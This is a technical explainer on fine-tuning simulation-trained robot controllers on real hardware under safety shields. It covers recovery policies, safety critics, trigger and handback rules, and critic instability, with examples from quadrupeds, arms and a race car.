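# Shielded fine-tuning of simulation-trained robot policies on real hardware

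## What is shielded fine-tuning on a real robot?

Shielded fine-tuning is a method for improving a robot's controller on the physical robot while limiting the damage the robot can do to itself and its surroundings. Engineers first train the controller in simulation, where falls do no physical damage, and then continue training on the real robot. During this stage, a component called a shield checks every action the controller selects. If a fall, collision or breakage looks likely, the shield switches to another controller built to return the robot to a safe state.

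A four-legged robot, roughly dog-sized, may trot well in simulation but stumble on a real floor, where its feet slip more than they did in simulation. It could learn to trot there by practising, but that means trying variations of its gait, and some of them tip it over. So its engineers limit how far the body may tilt and how low it may sink. The robot trots and learns until it crosses a limit, when a standing controller takes over, steadies the body and returns control.

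This case is a composite of details from real robots. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), several controllers that walked in simulation crouched or rocked in pitch on the hardware. In *SLowRL* (2026), Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues fine-tuned a jump on a Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped, with a shield that monitored pitch and roll. The average score rose from −19 to −7 in an hour. Their trotting results come from moving a controller between two simulators, so they are not evidence about a real floor. In earlier work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used limits on body height on a smaller Unitree robot, the A1.

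### How the robot learns

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Many times a second, the robot's software estimates the *state*, which for a quadruped includes body height, orientation, joint angles and velocities. A *policy*, usually a neural network, uses the state to compute an *action*, such as a target angle for each joint. The robot moves, and a formula written by the designers converts the result into a *reward*. To train a simulated quadruped to balance on two legs, Yang and colleagues used a reward of a constant minus $(z-0.45)^2$, where $z$ is the body's height in metres, so the robot scored highest with its body 45 centimetres up. During training, the policy picks its actions with some randomness because it has to try new actions to find better ones.

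The aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the randomness in the policy and the world, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A policy that acts 50 times a second takes those 100 steps in two seconds.

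A bad foothold may lead to a fall half a second later, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier action caused it. To do this, it uses a *value function*, which gives the return the robot can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. A variant, $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. These functions aren't known exactly for a real robot, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates them from experience, and training shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimated returns. A *safety critic* has the same structure but estimates the discounted chance of a future failure from a state and action.

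Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is *on-policy*, meaning that it updates the policy with a batch of data collected by the current policy, then discards the batch. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is *off-policy*, meaning that it stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Discarding data hardly matters in simulation, where thousands of robots can run at once, but a physical robot runs in real time. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that off-policy methods often need about ten times less data. Even so, Daneshmand and colleagues used PPO on their Go2, and they describe its inability to reuse data as a significant bottleneck. On-policy methods also assume that the current policy produced the data, which is not true on steps where the shield chose the action.

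### Why simulation is not enough

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how the simulator and the physical robot respond to the same action. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this gap from the performance loss it causes, defined as $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$ for a given policy. A large gap doesn't always cause a large loss, since a robust policy may do well on a robot that the simulator models badly. Contact is a major source of error because real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators use simplified contact models to stay fast. Smaller effects also add up, such as a sagging battery reducing the torque that the motors can deliver, or motors lagging behind their commands. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting such errors.

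The usual countermeasure is domain randomization, varying the simulator during training so that the policy cannot depend on any single version of it. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization (lighting, textures, backgrounds) from dynamics randomization (object masses, joint friction, contact forces). Randomization helps a good deal. As and colleagues trained one quadruped policy in 128 randomized environments and another in 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the first was less stable and earned much less reward. Daneshmand and colleagues argue, however, that randomization produces a cautious policy that leaves some of the robot's ability unused.

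Randomization also does not remove the need for practice on hardware. As and colleagues tested simulation-trained policies on three real robots, and all three did worse than in simulation. A robot arm found the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it, and a small race car overshot its parking spot. The third robot, a quadruped, is weaker evidence because the researchers had deliberately narrowed its simulated training. Further learning on the machines improved all three, but the experiments did not use a shield, and people handled the resets and safety.

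A shield can do part of that human work, but it makes the simulator a poorer match for the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that safety mechanisms such as virtual walls are common on real robots and rare in simulation, and that they change the robot's behaviour and can widen the gap. The same reasoning applies to a shield that engineers switch on only for the hardware stage. The policy then has to cope with sudden overrides it never met in training, as well as a slippery floor.

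### One control cycle

A shield has three parts. The *trigger* is the rule for when the shield takes control from the *learner policy*, the task policy that is still training. The *recovery policy* is the controller that runs the robot in the meantime. *Handback* is the return of control to the learner policy, which needs its own rule. Many papers, including Daneshmand et al., call a shield a "safety filter".

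Recovery policies tend to be designed for simple behavior. Daneshmand and colleagues trained theirs in simulation to reach a stable upright stance from a wide range of starting states, under varied masses, friction and external pushes, with a large penalty for any episode that ended in failure. The policy isn't trained for trotting or jumping, so the same one can serve several tasks. Yang and colleagues tried a neural network for recovery, but on the real robot a conventional controller that plans a short way ahead with a simplified physical model worked better.

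The system of Yang and colleagues shows how the parts fit together. One cycle runs as follows.

1. Sensors and estimation software produce the current state, including body height, tilt and velocities.
2. The learner policy reads the state and outputs a *proposed action*. Here that is a set of gait parameters, such as the stepping frequency, which a lower-level controller converts into motor torques.
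3. The shield compares the state with the trigger's limits. On the A1 these include a body height between 0.2 and 0.3 metres and a roll and pitch of at most 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees.
4. If the learner policy already has control and the state is within the limits, the proposed action goes through unchanged. If the state is outside them, the recovery policy supplies the *executed action* instead.
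5. If the recovery policy had control on the previous step, being back within the limits does not suffice. The shield first forecasts whether the learner policy would stay within them for the next several steps. (On the physical A1 the computing budget did not allow this, and the recovery policy simply ran for one second.)
6. The robot carries out the executed action, and the software observes the next state and the reward.
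7. The software stores the state, the proposed action and the reward, after subtracting 1 from the reward if the recovery policy acted.

If the robot leans 0.20 radians, it executes the action the learner policy proposed, and the stored record looks like any other. A few steps later it leans 0.28 radians, and the record now pairs the learner policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery policy's action, which the robot executed instead. Yang and colleagues store the proposed action deliberately. They treat the recovery policy as part of the environment, so that the learner policy learns that certain proposals lead to a lower score. Other designers store the executed action, which affects learning differently. After enough steps (4,000 for two of the three hardware tasks), the algorithm updates the learner policy but not the recovery policy, and the cycle resumes.

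The trigger in step 3 depends only on the state, whereas a safety critic also scores the proposed action. In both designs, the shield selects which controller's action reaches the motors at every step. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which the shield overrides the learner policy, so 400 overrides in a batch of 4,000 steps would be a rate of 10%. A *residual failure* is a fall, collision, breakage or human rescue that happens while the shield is active. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these occur and attribute them to imperfections in the recovery policy and the trigger.

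Of their three hardware tasks, only balancing on two legs started from a simulation-trained policy. For the other two, they trained policies from scratch on the robot, under the same shield.

### Where shields come from

The word "shield" originally had a stricter meaning than it does in most current uses. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and three co-authors proposed attaching a component, called a shield, to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, and *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits both papers for it. An algorithm generated these early shields from a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

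One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank with an inflow valve. Part of its rule reads:

$$G(\textit{level}>0)\;\wedge\;G(\textit{level}<100)\;\wedge\;G\big((\textit{open}\wedge X\,\textit{close})\rightarrow XX\,\textit{close}\wedge XXX\,\textit{close}\big)$$

$G$ means "at every step from now on", $X$ means "at the next step", $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Under the first three clauses, the tank must never run dry, it must never overflow, and a valve that closes must stay closed for at least three one-second steps, which limits wear. Under a fourth clause, a valve that opens must stay open for at least three steps.

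In the model, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open and 0 to 1 litres flow out. The algorithm uses the rule and the model to build a game, with 602 states in this example, in which the environment can choose any flows within those bounds. It then finds every state from which the controller can keep the rule whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that stay within that set. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres may arrive in that time, which could fill a tank that already holds 94 litres.

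Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule and blocks no action unnecessarily, provided that the model covers everything the environment can do. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, the proof would no longer apply and the tank could overflow. They tested shields only in simulation, on grid worlds, a simple driving task, an Atari game and the tank.

They described two placements for a shield. It can act before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, which suits a valve with two settings, or it can act after the learner and replace an unsafe choice. Systems that switch to a recovery policy follow the second pattern, but mostly without the logic. Yang and colleagues and Daneshmand and colleagues set thresholds on the state. Recovery RL, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, relies on a safety critic. Other systems use a physics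 model to predict what will happen next.

None of these has the guarantee. No description of a legged robot on a real floor is as short and trustworthy as the bounds on a tank's inflow. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a rigorous method for computing which states of a continuous system are unsafe, needs exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. It is intractable for models of a legged robot's whole body, according to *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the task performance their method loses when its model is inaccurate, assuming linear dynamics, but they do not prove that the robot stays upright.

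### Constrained optimization and fixed policies

Constrained optimization also goes by the name of safe reinforcement learning, and it works quite differently. The designer gives each state a cost $C(s)$. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues the cost was 1 when the body dropped below 0.1 metres and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

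$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C(s_t)\right]\le h$$

for some threshold $h$. This is a condition on an average. Ignore the discount, end each episode at the first step below the height limit, and set $h$ to 0.05: a policy that falls in one episode out of twenty passes. Methods such as constrained policy optimization apply the condition when they update the policy. Between updates nothing checks an individual action before it reaches the motors, and early in training, when the policy explores most, the condition may not hold at all.

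On hardware, the difference decides whether training can start. Yang and colleagues left the unshielded methods, including a constrained one, out of their A1 experiments because these could not collect the ten trajectories needed for a single update without falling. They mention this in the paper without a measured comparison, but it is plausible for a 12.7-kilogram robot on four thin legs. They also combine the two approaches by subtracting 1 from the reward, a soft penalty, each time the hard override intervenes.

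A shield can also guard a policy that has stopped learning. Alshiekh and colleagues noted this for shields that act after the learner, since these require nothing special of the policy. Shirwatkar and colleagues built such a system for a real Go2 that walks among objects it must not step on. About three times a second, a physics engine simulates the next five planned footsteps, and if it predicts a collision, an optimizer searches for other footholds. The system needs the obstacles' shapes and positions in advance. The walking policy stays frozen, so each intervention changes only where the robot steps on that occasion.

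During fine-tuning, each intervention also enters the training data and so affects what the policy does next. After an hour of training, the policy is different from the one the engineers tested, and a trigger that suited the original may now be too loose or too strict. Yang and colleagues adjusted their limits on the real A1 while a random policy drove it, which at least exposed the trigger to less orderly behaviour than a trained gait.

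## What goes wrong when a simulation-trained policy keeps learning without a shield?

A policy that works tolerably well on a robot can get much worse when training resumes on the robot. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two degrees of damage. *Unlearning* is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning, from which the policy may recover. *Forgetting* is a drop so deep that further training hardly ever restores the original skill. On one of the paper's simulated kitchen tasks, two standard algorithms fell to nearly 0% success when fine-tuning began and did not recover. Those policies had learned from recorded data rather than in a simulator, but a simulation-trained policy faces a similar problem because its critic also suddenly receives data unlike the data it learned from.

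### How a wrong critic spoils a good policy

This could happen with the race car that As and colleagues trained to park. Their simulator models drifting poorly, so a critic trained in it could assign a high value to a fast, late approach that ends on the mark in simulation but slides past it on the real floor.

An off-policy algorithm such as SAC corrects the critic by moving its estimate for each stored step toward a target:

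$$y=r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),\qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})$$

Only the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$ in the target come from the robot. The rest is an estimate from $\bar Q$, a slowly updated copy of the critic. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the true value of the next state and action is 2, but the critic estimates it at 10. The target is then 10.9 instead of 2.98, so the error in the next step's value carries over into the current step's target.

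The policy network, or *actor*, then follows the critic's estimates. If the critic overestimates some actions, the actor is most likely to end up choosing those. The new policy takes the robot to states that the simulated training rarely covered, where the critic has even less data, so the next round of updates starts from worse estimates. As and colleagues call this the downward spiral.

They use a bound by Kakade and Langford to show when an update helps. For one update from policy $\pi_n$ to $\pi_{n+1}$ it reads:

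$$J(\pi_{n+1})-J(\pi_n)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{n+1}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(A^{\pi_n}(s_t,a_t)-2\,|\epsilon(s_t,a_t)|\Big)\right]$$

The *advantage* $A^{\pi_n}$ is the amount by which an action beats the old policy's average choice in that state, and $\epsilon$ is the critic's error. The subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ means that the average is over states the *new* policy visits, so a critic that is accurate everywhere the old policy went can still ruin the update.

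As and colleagues measured these errors on a simulated race car with a mild mismatch in its dynamics. After each episode, they compared the critic's estimates with the returns the car then collected. In the unstable run, the critic overestimated the value of a large share of the new states. In a run with their stabilizing changes, most errors were just above zero.

Underestimation can also cause problems. Zhou and colleagues found estimates that were too low because their pre-training deliberately pushed down the value of actions missing from the recorded data. When fine-tuning began, the targets used those low values and spread the underestimation to the new data. *Cal-QL* (2023) explains how low estimates can lead the actor to favor worse actions. Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a poor one 5, and the critic puts both at 3. If the robot happens to try the poor action, the critic raises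 its value to 5, and the poor action now ranks first. The actor only needs the critic to rank actions correctly, but overestimates and underestimates can both change the ranking.

### Why the actor should move slowly

As and colleagues explain the spiral as a race between the two networks. If the policy and the contents of the replay buffer stayed fixed, repeated updates would bring the critic to a resting point, its *equilibrium*. The critic's *tracking error* $e$ is its distance from that point. In their analysis each critic step shrinks the error by a factor $q$, a number below 1, so after $M$ steps

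$$e_M\le q^{M}e_0$$

The actor then updates using the current critic. This update differs from the one a settled critic would produce by at most a constant times $q^M e_0$. The update also changes the targets and, in the next episode, the data. Both changes move the equilibrium, so the critic is again away from it.

With an illustrative value of $q=0.99$, 99% of the tracking error remains at each actor update if the actor updates after every critic step ($M=1$). About 82% remains with $M=20$, and about 37% with $M=100$.

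Making the actor wait helps more than it might seem from the 82%, because the error accumulates over successive actor updates. If each actor update pushes the equilibrium a distance $d$ further off, the error at each actor update settles at $d\,q^M/(1-q^M)$, which is $99d$ for $M=1$, about $4.5d$ for $M=20$ and about $0.6d$ for $M=100$. Lowering the actor's learning rate also helps, since smaller policy changes make $d$ smaller.

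A neural network has no single $q$, so the numbers only illustrate the general pattern. Whatever the value of $M$, the equilibrium depends on what the buffer contains, and even a fully converged critic can be wrong about actions the robot has never tried.

In simulation, As and colleagues tested $M$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 20 on an arm, a race car, a quadruped and a humanoid. To imitate the sim-to-real gap, they changed the physics between the two training stages, such as by making the floor more slippery or replacing the arm's cube with a soft ball. Training became much more stable as $M$ rose and the actor's learning rate fell. TD3, another off-policy algorithm, showed the same pattern.

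### More than a hundred runs on three robots

The hardware study by As and colleagues is unusually large for this field, with over 100 training runs and three random seeds per experiment. The Franka Emika Panda arm received a small greyscale camera image and the gripper's position and opening as input. The Unitree Go1 quadruped followed speed and turning commands. To check whether SAC caused the weak initial performance on hardware, they also deployed policies trained with PPO, which also performed far below the level that SAC reached after further learning.

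The first of the three measures they tested was keeping old data. The learner draws each training batch from both an older buffer and the new run, half from each at first, and the share of new data rises to 100%. In the main test, each experiment consisted of four trials in a row, and each trial after the first could reuse data from the earlier ones. Performance rose on all three robots as the data accumulated. A laboratory that trains only once has no earlier real data to reuse, but it can keep the simulator's data instead. When As and colleagues did this, phasing the data out over five episodes because it describes the wrong physics, learning was also faster and more stable.

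Their second measure, the warm start, is for cases where the old data is unavailable. The robot runs the simulation-trained policy for a while without any updates, which fills the buffer with real experience. The third measure is to delay and slow the actor's updates, with one actor update for every 20 critic updates and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The table lists the settings and the results of leaving out the second or third measure.

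| | Franka arm | Unitree Go1 | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Lift a cube to a target | Follow speed commands | Park at a target |
| Steps per episode | 250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Critic updates per real step | 5 | about 1 | 5 |
| Warm start | 5,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 1,250 steps |
| Without the warm start | Still learned well | Performance dropped | Performance dropped |
| Without the delayed, slower actor | Did not improve | Did not improve | Did not improve |

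The last row is the strongest result because those runs had a warm start and still failed, on three very different machines. But the comparison changed the delay and the learning rate together, so we can't tell how much each contributed on hardware. With the full recipe, the arm grasped almost perfectly after roughly ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 episodes, which is less than a minute and a half of driving at 60 control steps a second.

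Zhou and colleagues provide independent hardware evidence for the warm start, though from a single task, in which a Franka arm had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The policy, trained on about 17,000 recorded real steps, succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before fine-tuning and in all 20 after 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning. A method that trained a new policy from scratch, with the same recorded data in its buffer, had no successes in 50 minutes.

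### Using the simulator's value function as a guide

A different response is to stop asking the critic to adapt. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, keep the value function from simulation, $V_{\text{sim}}$, and build it into the reward:

$$\bar r(s,s')=r(s)+\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')-V_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

One task is hammering a nail. The ordinary reward depends only on how far the nail stands above the board, so the policy gets no extra reward for a good swing until the hammer hits the nail. With the added terms, it gets extra reward immediately for each step that brings the arm into a more promising state.

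SGFT also shortens the planning horizon. The robot maximizes the new reward over only $H$ steps and uses $V_{\text{sim}}$ in place of all later rewards. $H$ is 1 in one version and 4 in the other. The robot then has to learn from real data only how to reach the next good state, while the ranking of states comes from the simulator.

This seems to contradict the previous account, in which the simulator's critic caused the trouble. The difference lies in what Yin and colleagues take from it. They assume that the simulator orders *states* sensibly even when it is wrong about which action leads where. Formally, $V_{\text{sim}}$ must be "improvable" on the real robot, meaning that in every state some action satisfies

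$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s')\right]-V_{\text{sim}}(s)\ge -r(s)$$

Their example is a pendulum with friction that the simulator omits. The motor can add enough torque to cancel the friction, so the real pendulum can make every motion the simulated one made, and the old ranking still holds. The assumption looks less safe for a legged robot on ice, where there may be no joint command that produces the push the simulator predicted.

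Yin and colleagues tested SGFT on a real Franka arm with five tasks: hammering, inserting a table leg into its hole, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Policies straight from simulation, including those trained with heavy domain randomization, did poorly on all five. SGFT reached 100% success on hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% on insertion within two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning methods learned more slowly, and their performance dropped sharply at times. One of these baselines added $V_{\text{sim}}$ to the reward but kept the long horizon. It also did worse than SGFT, so the reshaped reward alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers found tuning for the real robot time-consuming with every method they tried.

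These runs had no recovery policy, but Yin and colleagues confined the gripper to a rectangular workspace so that the arm could not dangerously hit the table or objects outside the workspace. A fixed boundary like this prevents many of the worst outcomes for an arm bolted to a bench, but a walking robot could still fall over anywhere inside it.

### Falling and getting up again

*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that let a walking robot fall while it learned. The system continued training gaits from simulation on a Unitree A1, outdoors on a lawn and indoors on carpet, a doormat with crevices and memory foam. At first, the robot barely moved with the forward gait on the lawn and tended to trip with the backward gait. Indoors, it twitched violently with the sideways gait and fell before finishing the motion. The robot performed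 these gaits consistently after less than two hours on the lawn and less than two and a half hours on each indoor surface, including battery changes and repairs.

The system already used some of the techniques that As and colleagues later tested. The robot first ran its old policy for 5,000 steps to fill the buffer. The algorithm trained ten critics and computed each target from two chosen at random, to limit overestimation.

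When the robot fell, a second policy stood it up again. Smith and colleagues had trained this policy in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre in random orientations, and it worked every time on hardware. It resembles the recovery policies in shielded systems, but it acted only after a fall, so it saved people from resetting the robot without softening the impact. People still had to carry the A1 back when it wandered out of its area. Letting the robot fall and then recover suits a small, sturdy quadruped on grass. Falls would be expensive with a heavy humanoid, and a car that hits a wall may be too damaged to reset.

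### Exploration noise and bad updates

An unshielded robot can come to harm in two ways while it learns. The first is exploration noise, the random variation that can tip over even a robot with a sound gait. This risk is present from the first step. Engineers can reduce it by lowering the noise, but the robot then learns more slowly. During a warm start this is the only new risk, because the policy does not change.

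The other is a bad update, which changes the policy itself. Switching off the noise does not help then, because the action the policy outputs without noise has become dangerous. The change can also be abrupt. As and colleagues train between episodes, with 1,250 critic updates each time. In their baseline the actor updates just as often, so the robot starts each episode with a policy that is 1,250 updates away from the last one it ran. Their recipe reduces this to about 62 much smaller updates. Daneshmand and colleagues limit the damage by training only a small low-rank adapter on top of a frozen network.

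A shield covers both cases because its check does not depend on the cause of the danger. But by blocking dangerous actions, it can also keep the critic from correcting its overestimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that ordinary online learning corrects overestimates by itself, because the policy tries the action that looks good and gets a bad result. Suppose the race car's critic still overrates the fast approach, and a shield brakes the car before it can slide, so the buffer contains no slide. Unless the stored data marks the blocked proposal as bad, the overestimate remains, the actor proposes the same approach in the next episode, and the shield has to brake again.

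## When does the shield take over, and when does it give control back?

The best moment for the shield to take over is the last one at which the recovery policy can still save the robot, so it depends on both the recovery policy and the robot. A shield that brakes the race car on every fast approach also stops approaches that would have ended on the mark, while one that waits until the car is sliding brakes too late. Nobody can compute the best moment exactly for a walking robot, so designers approximate it with fixed limits on the state, a learned estimate of risk, or a forecast from a model of the robot's motion.

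### Limits on the state

The trigger that Yang and colleagues used on the A1 is a list of limits. Besides the limits on body height, roll and pitch described earlier, it caps two speeds. The learner policy keeps control only while

$$0.2\le z\le 0.3,\qquad \max(|\phi|,|\theta|)\le 0.26,\qquad \max(|\dot y|,|\dot\phi|)\le 0.5$$

where $z$ is the body's height in metres, $\phi$ and $\theta$ are roll and pitch in radians, $\dot y$ is the sideways speed in metres per second, and $\dot\phi$ is the roll rate in radians per second. For the heavier Unitree Laikago, which they used in simulation, the height limits are 0.4 and 0.55 metres.

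The speed limits catch a robot that is still level but about to tip. The team chose a first version of the limits using the *capture point*, the spot where a robot would have to place its foot to stop. In the simplest pendulum model, this point lies $\dot y\sqrt{z/g}$ to the side of the body, where $\dot y$ is the sideways speed, $z$ is the height and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. At a height of 0.25 metres and a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, that is about 8 centimetres, within the 10 centimetres the team allowed for the A1.

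Engineers can read such a list, test it on the robot and correct it by hand, and it needs no training data. But each limit checks one variable on its own. A robot tilted by 0.25 radians and rolling outward at 0.49 radians per second passes the check, although it will cross the tilt limit in about 0.02 seconds. A robot tilted by 0.27 radians triggers the recovery policy even if it is already swinging back upright. The list also ignores the proposed action, so a dangerous command goes through if the current state is within the limits.

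### Learned safety critics

A safety critic rates the state and the proposed action together. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs on the recursion

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. At a failure, the risk is 1 and the recursion stops because the episode ends. In any other state, the risk is the average risk one step later, multiplied by the discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. The recovery policy takes over when the risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold.

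If a robot's current course is certain to end in a collision $n$ steps from now, the risk is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,n}$. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the shield allows the action 12 steps before the collision, when the risk is 0.28, and switches to recovery 11 steps before it, when the risk is 0.31. At 50 steps a second, this leaves 0.22 seconds to recover. If the collision has a 50% chance of happening, the risk halves, and the shield switches 4 steps ahead instead of 11. Raising the discount to 0.99 moves the switch for a certain collision to 119 steps ahead. Thananjeyan and colleagues warn against setting the discount too high, because the estimated risk then spreads over so much of the robot's surroundings that the critic can barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

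The critic needs examples of failures before it can predict them. For the navigation tasks, the researchers started the robot in various places and steered it toward the nearest obstacle. For a simulated arm that had to pull one block from a group without toppling any, they guided the gripper toward the block and added noise to its commands once it was close. They normally used 20,000 recorded steps on this task, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping this preparation hurt performance badly, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards hurt it much less.

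A risk estimate also depends on which policy will be controlling the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy, so if the recovery policy usually rescues the arm near an obstacle, the critic learns that going near the obstacle carries little risk. In principle, a perfect critic of this kind would allow the task policy to continue until the last safe moment, which leaves no margin for error when the critic is imperfect.

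Yang and colleagues went to the other extreme in a version of Recovery RL they built for comparison, training its critic in simulation on a policy that maximized failures. On a simulated catwalk gait, in which the left and right feet land close together, this critic activated the recovery policy for about 486,000 steps, compared with 116,000 for their own method. The robot also fell 603 times, compared with 335. This result is evidence against a worst-case critic more than against safety critics in general.

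A critic can also rate the recovery policy directly. *SAC-Loco* (2025) does this for a quadruped. The researchers start the robot in risky states, run the recovery policy, and record whether it succeeds. A network then learns to predict the outcome, and a low prediction triggers the switch to the recovery policy. This comes close to finding the last safe moment to switch, but the network's only input is the robot's observations, so it cannot detect when the learner policy is about to make a safe state unsafe.

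The earlier *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) handles this case. It first trains a task policy and a protective policy in simulation, then trains a "one-step safety estimator" to predict how well the protective policy would do if the task policy acted once more before the protective policy took over. Replacing the estimator with the protective policy's ordinary value function, which assumes that the protective policy is already in control, lowered the average reward from 1,701 to 1,081 on a simulated one-legged hopper and from 1,656 to 1,383 on a two-legged walker. The choice made little difference on two steadier robots. Yu and colleagues suspect that an unstable robot needs the protective policy more, so a score that ignores the next task action overstates its safety more seriously.

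### Forecasts from a model

A shield can forecast the motion instead of learning a risk score. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) forecast one step with the learner policy's action and then a fixed number of steps with the recovery policy. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from the system's data and gives each prediction an uncertainty, which is larger where data is scarce.

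Each forecast step is therefore an ellipsoid of likely states instead of a single point. The shield lets the proposed action through if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last one lies inside an *invariant set*, a region that the recovery policy never leaves once the system is in it. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. It is a linear controller,

$$u=u_{eq}-K(x-x_{eq})$$

which pushes the state $x$ back toward a balance point $x_{eq}$ in proportion to the deviation, with $K$ setting the strength and $u_{eq}$ being the action that holds the balance. Its simplicity lets the computer calculate the ellipsoids with formulas instead of simulating many random futures. By the formula they quote for sampling, a shield that tolerates a failure chance of one in ten thousand per step would need about 46,000 simulated futures for each check.

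Unlike most robot shields, this method guarantees a limit on the chance of failure. If the chance of failure at each step is at most $\epsilon_t$, the chance of failure over $T$ steps is at most the sum of these values. With $\epsilon_t=10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the system has at least a 90% chance of staying safe. The proof assumes that the engineers already have the recovery policy and its invariant set, that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the true distribution of future states is close to Gaussian.

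Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield only in simulation, on ten tasks. Some violations occurred early in training, while the model was poorly calibrated, but there were none on any task by the end. The most robot-like task was Hopper, a one-legged machine with 11 observed state variables, where the shield intervened at every step. The machine earned one point per step for staying upright and collected exactly 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, so the linear controller was in control throughout and the learner policy never moved the machine. The researchers attribute this to the recovery policy and its small verified region. Verification would be harder still for a quadruped with twelve joints.

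*Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robot arms, uses a learned predictive model instead of an invariant set to check each proposed action for failures in the next few steps.

### Why control flickers

With the limits of Yang and colleagues, the simplest handback rule returns control as soon as the state is inside the limits again. If the learner policy tilts the robot to 0.27 radians, the recovery policy brings it back to 0.25, then the learner policy resumes the same gait and tilts it to 0.27 again. The cycle repeats, so the robot stays near the limits and the learner policy never runs long enough to show whether its gait works. Yu and colleagues observed the same oscillation with a single threshold on their safety score, and add that it can take the robot into states unfamiliar to both policies.

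In principle, the recovery policy should act for the smallest number of steps after which the learner policy can continue without another switch. Yang and colleagues define this rule, but searching for that number takes too much computation to run in real time. They use a simpler check instead. If $C_{\text{tri}}$ is the set of states outside the limits, the action is

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{safe}}(s_t) & \text{if } s_t\in C_{\text{tri}}\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{safe}}(s_t) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{safe}} \text{ acted at } t-1 \text{ and some } \hat s_{t+1},\dots,\hat s_{t+w}\in C_{\text{tri}}\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{learner}}(s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

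A *centroidal dynamics model* forecasts the states $\hat s$ over the next $w$ steps, assuming the learner policy is in control. The model treats the robot as one rigid body pushed by forces at its feet and tracks its position, orientation and velocities. The shield runs the forecast only when the recovery policy is in control, so the learner policy can practise close to the limits without interference.

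One step lasts 0.016 seconds. Suppose the recovery policy has reduced the tilt to 0.24 radians, but the learner policy's gait would tip the body outward at a steady 0.2 radians per second. With $w=5$, the forecast ends at 0.256 radians, which is inside the limit, so the learner policy regains control. With $w=10$, it reaches 0.272 radians, which is over the limit, so the recovery policy stays in control. With $w=0$, there is no forecast, and the rule is the same as the simple rule.

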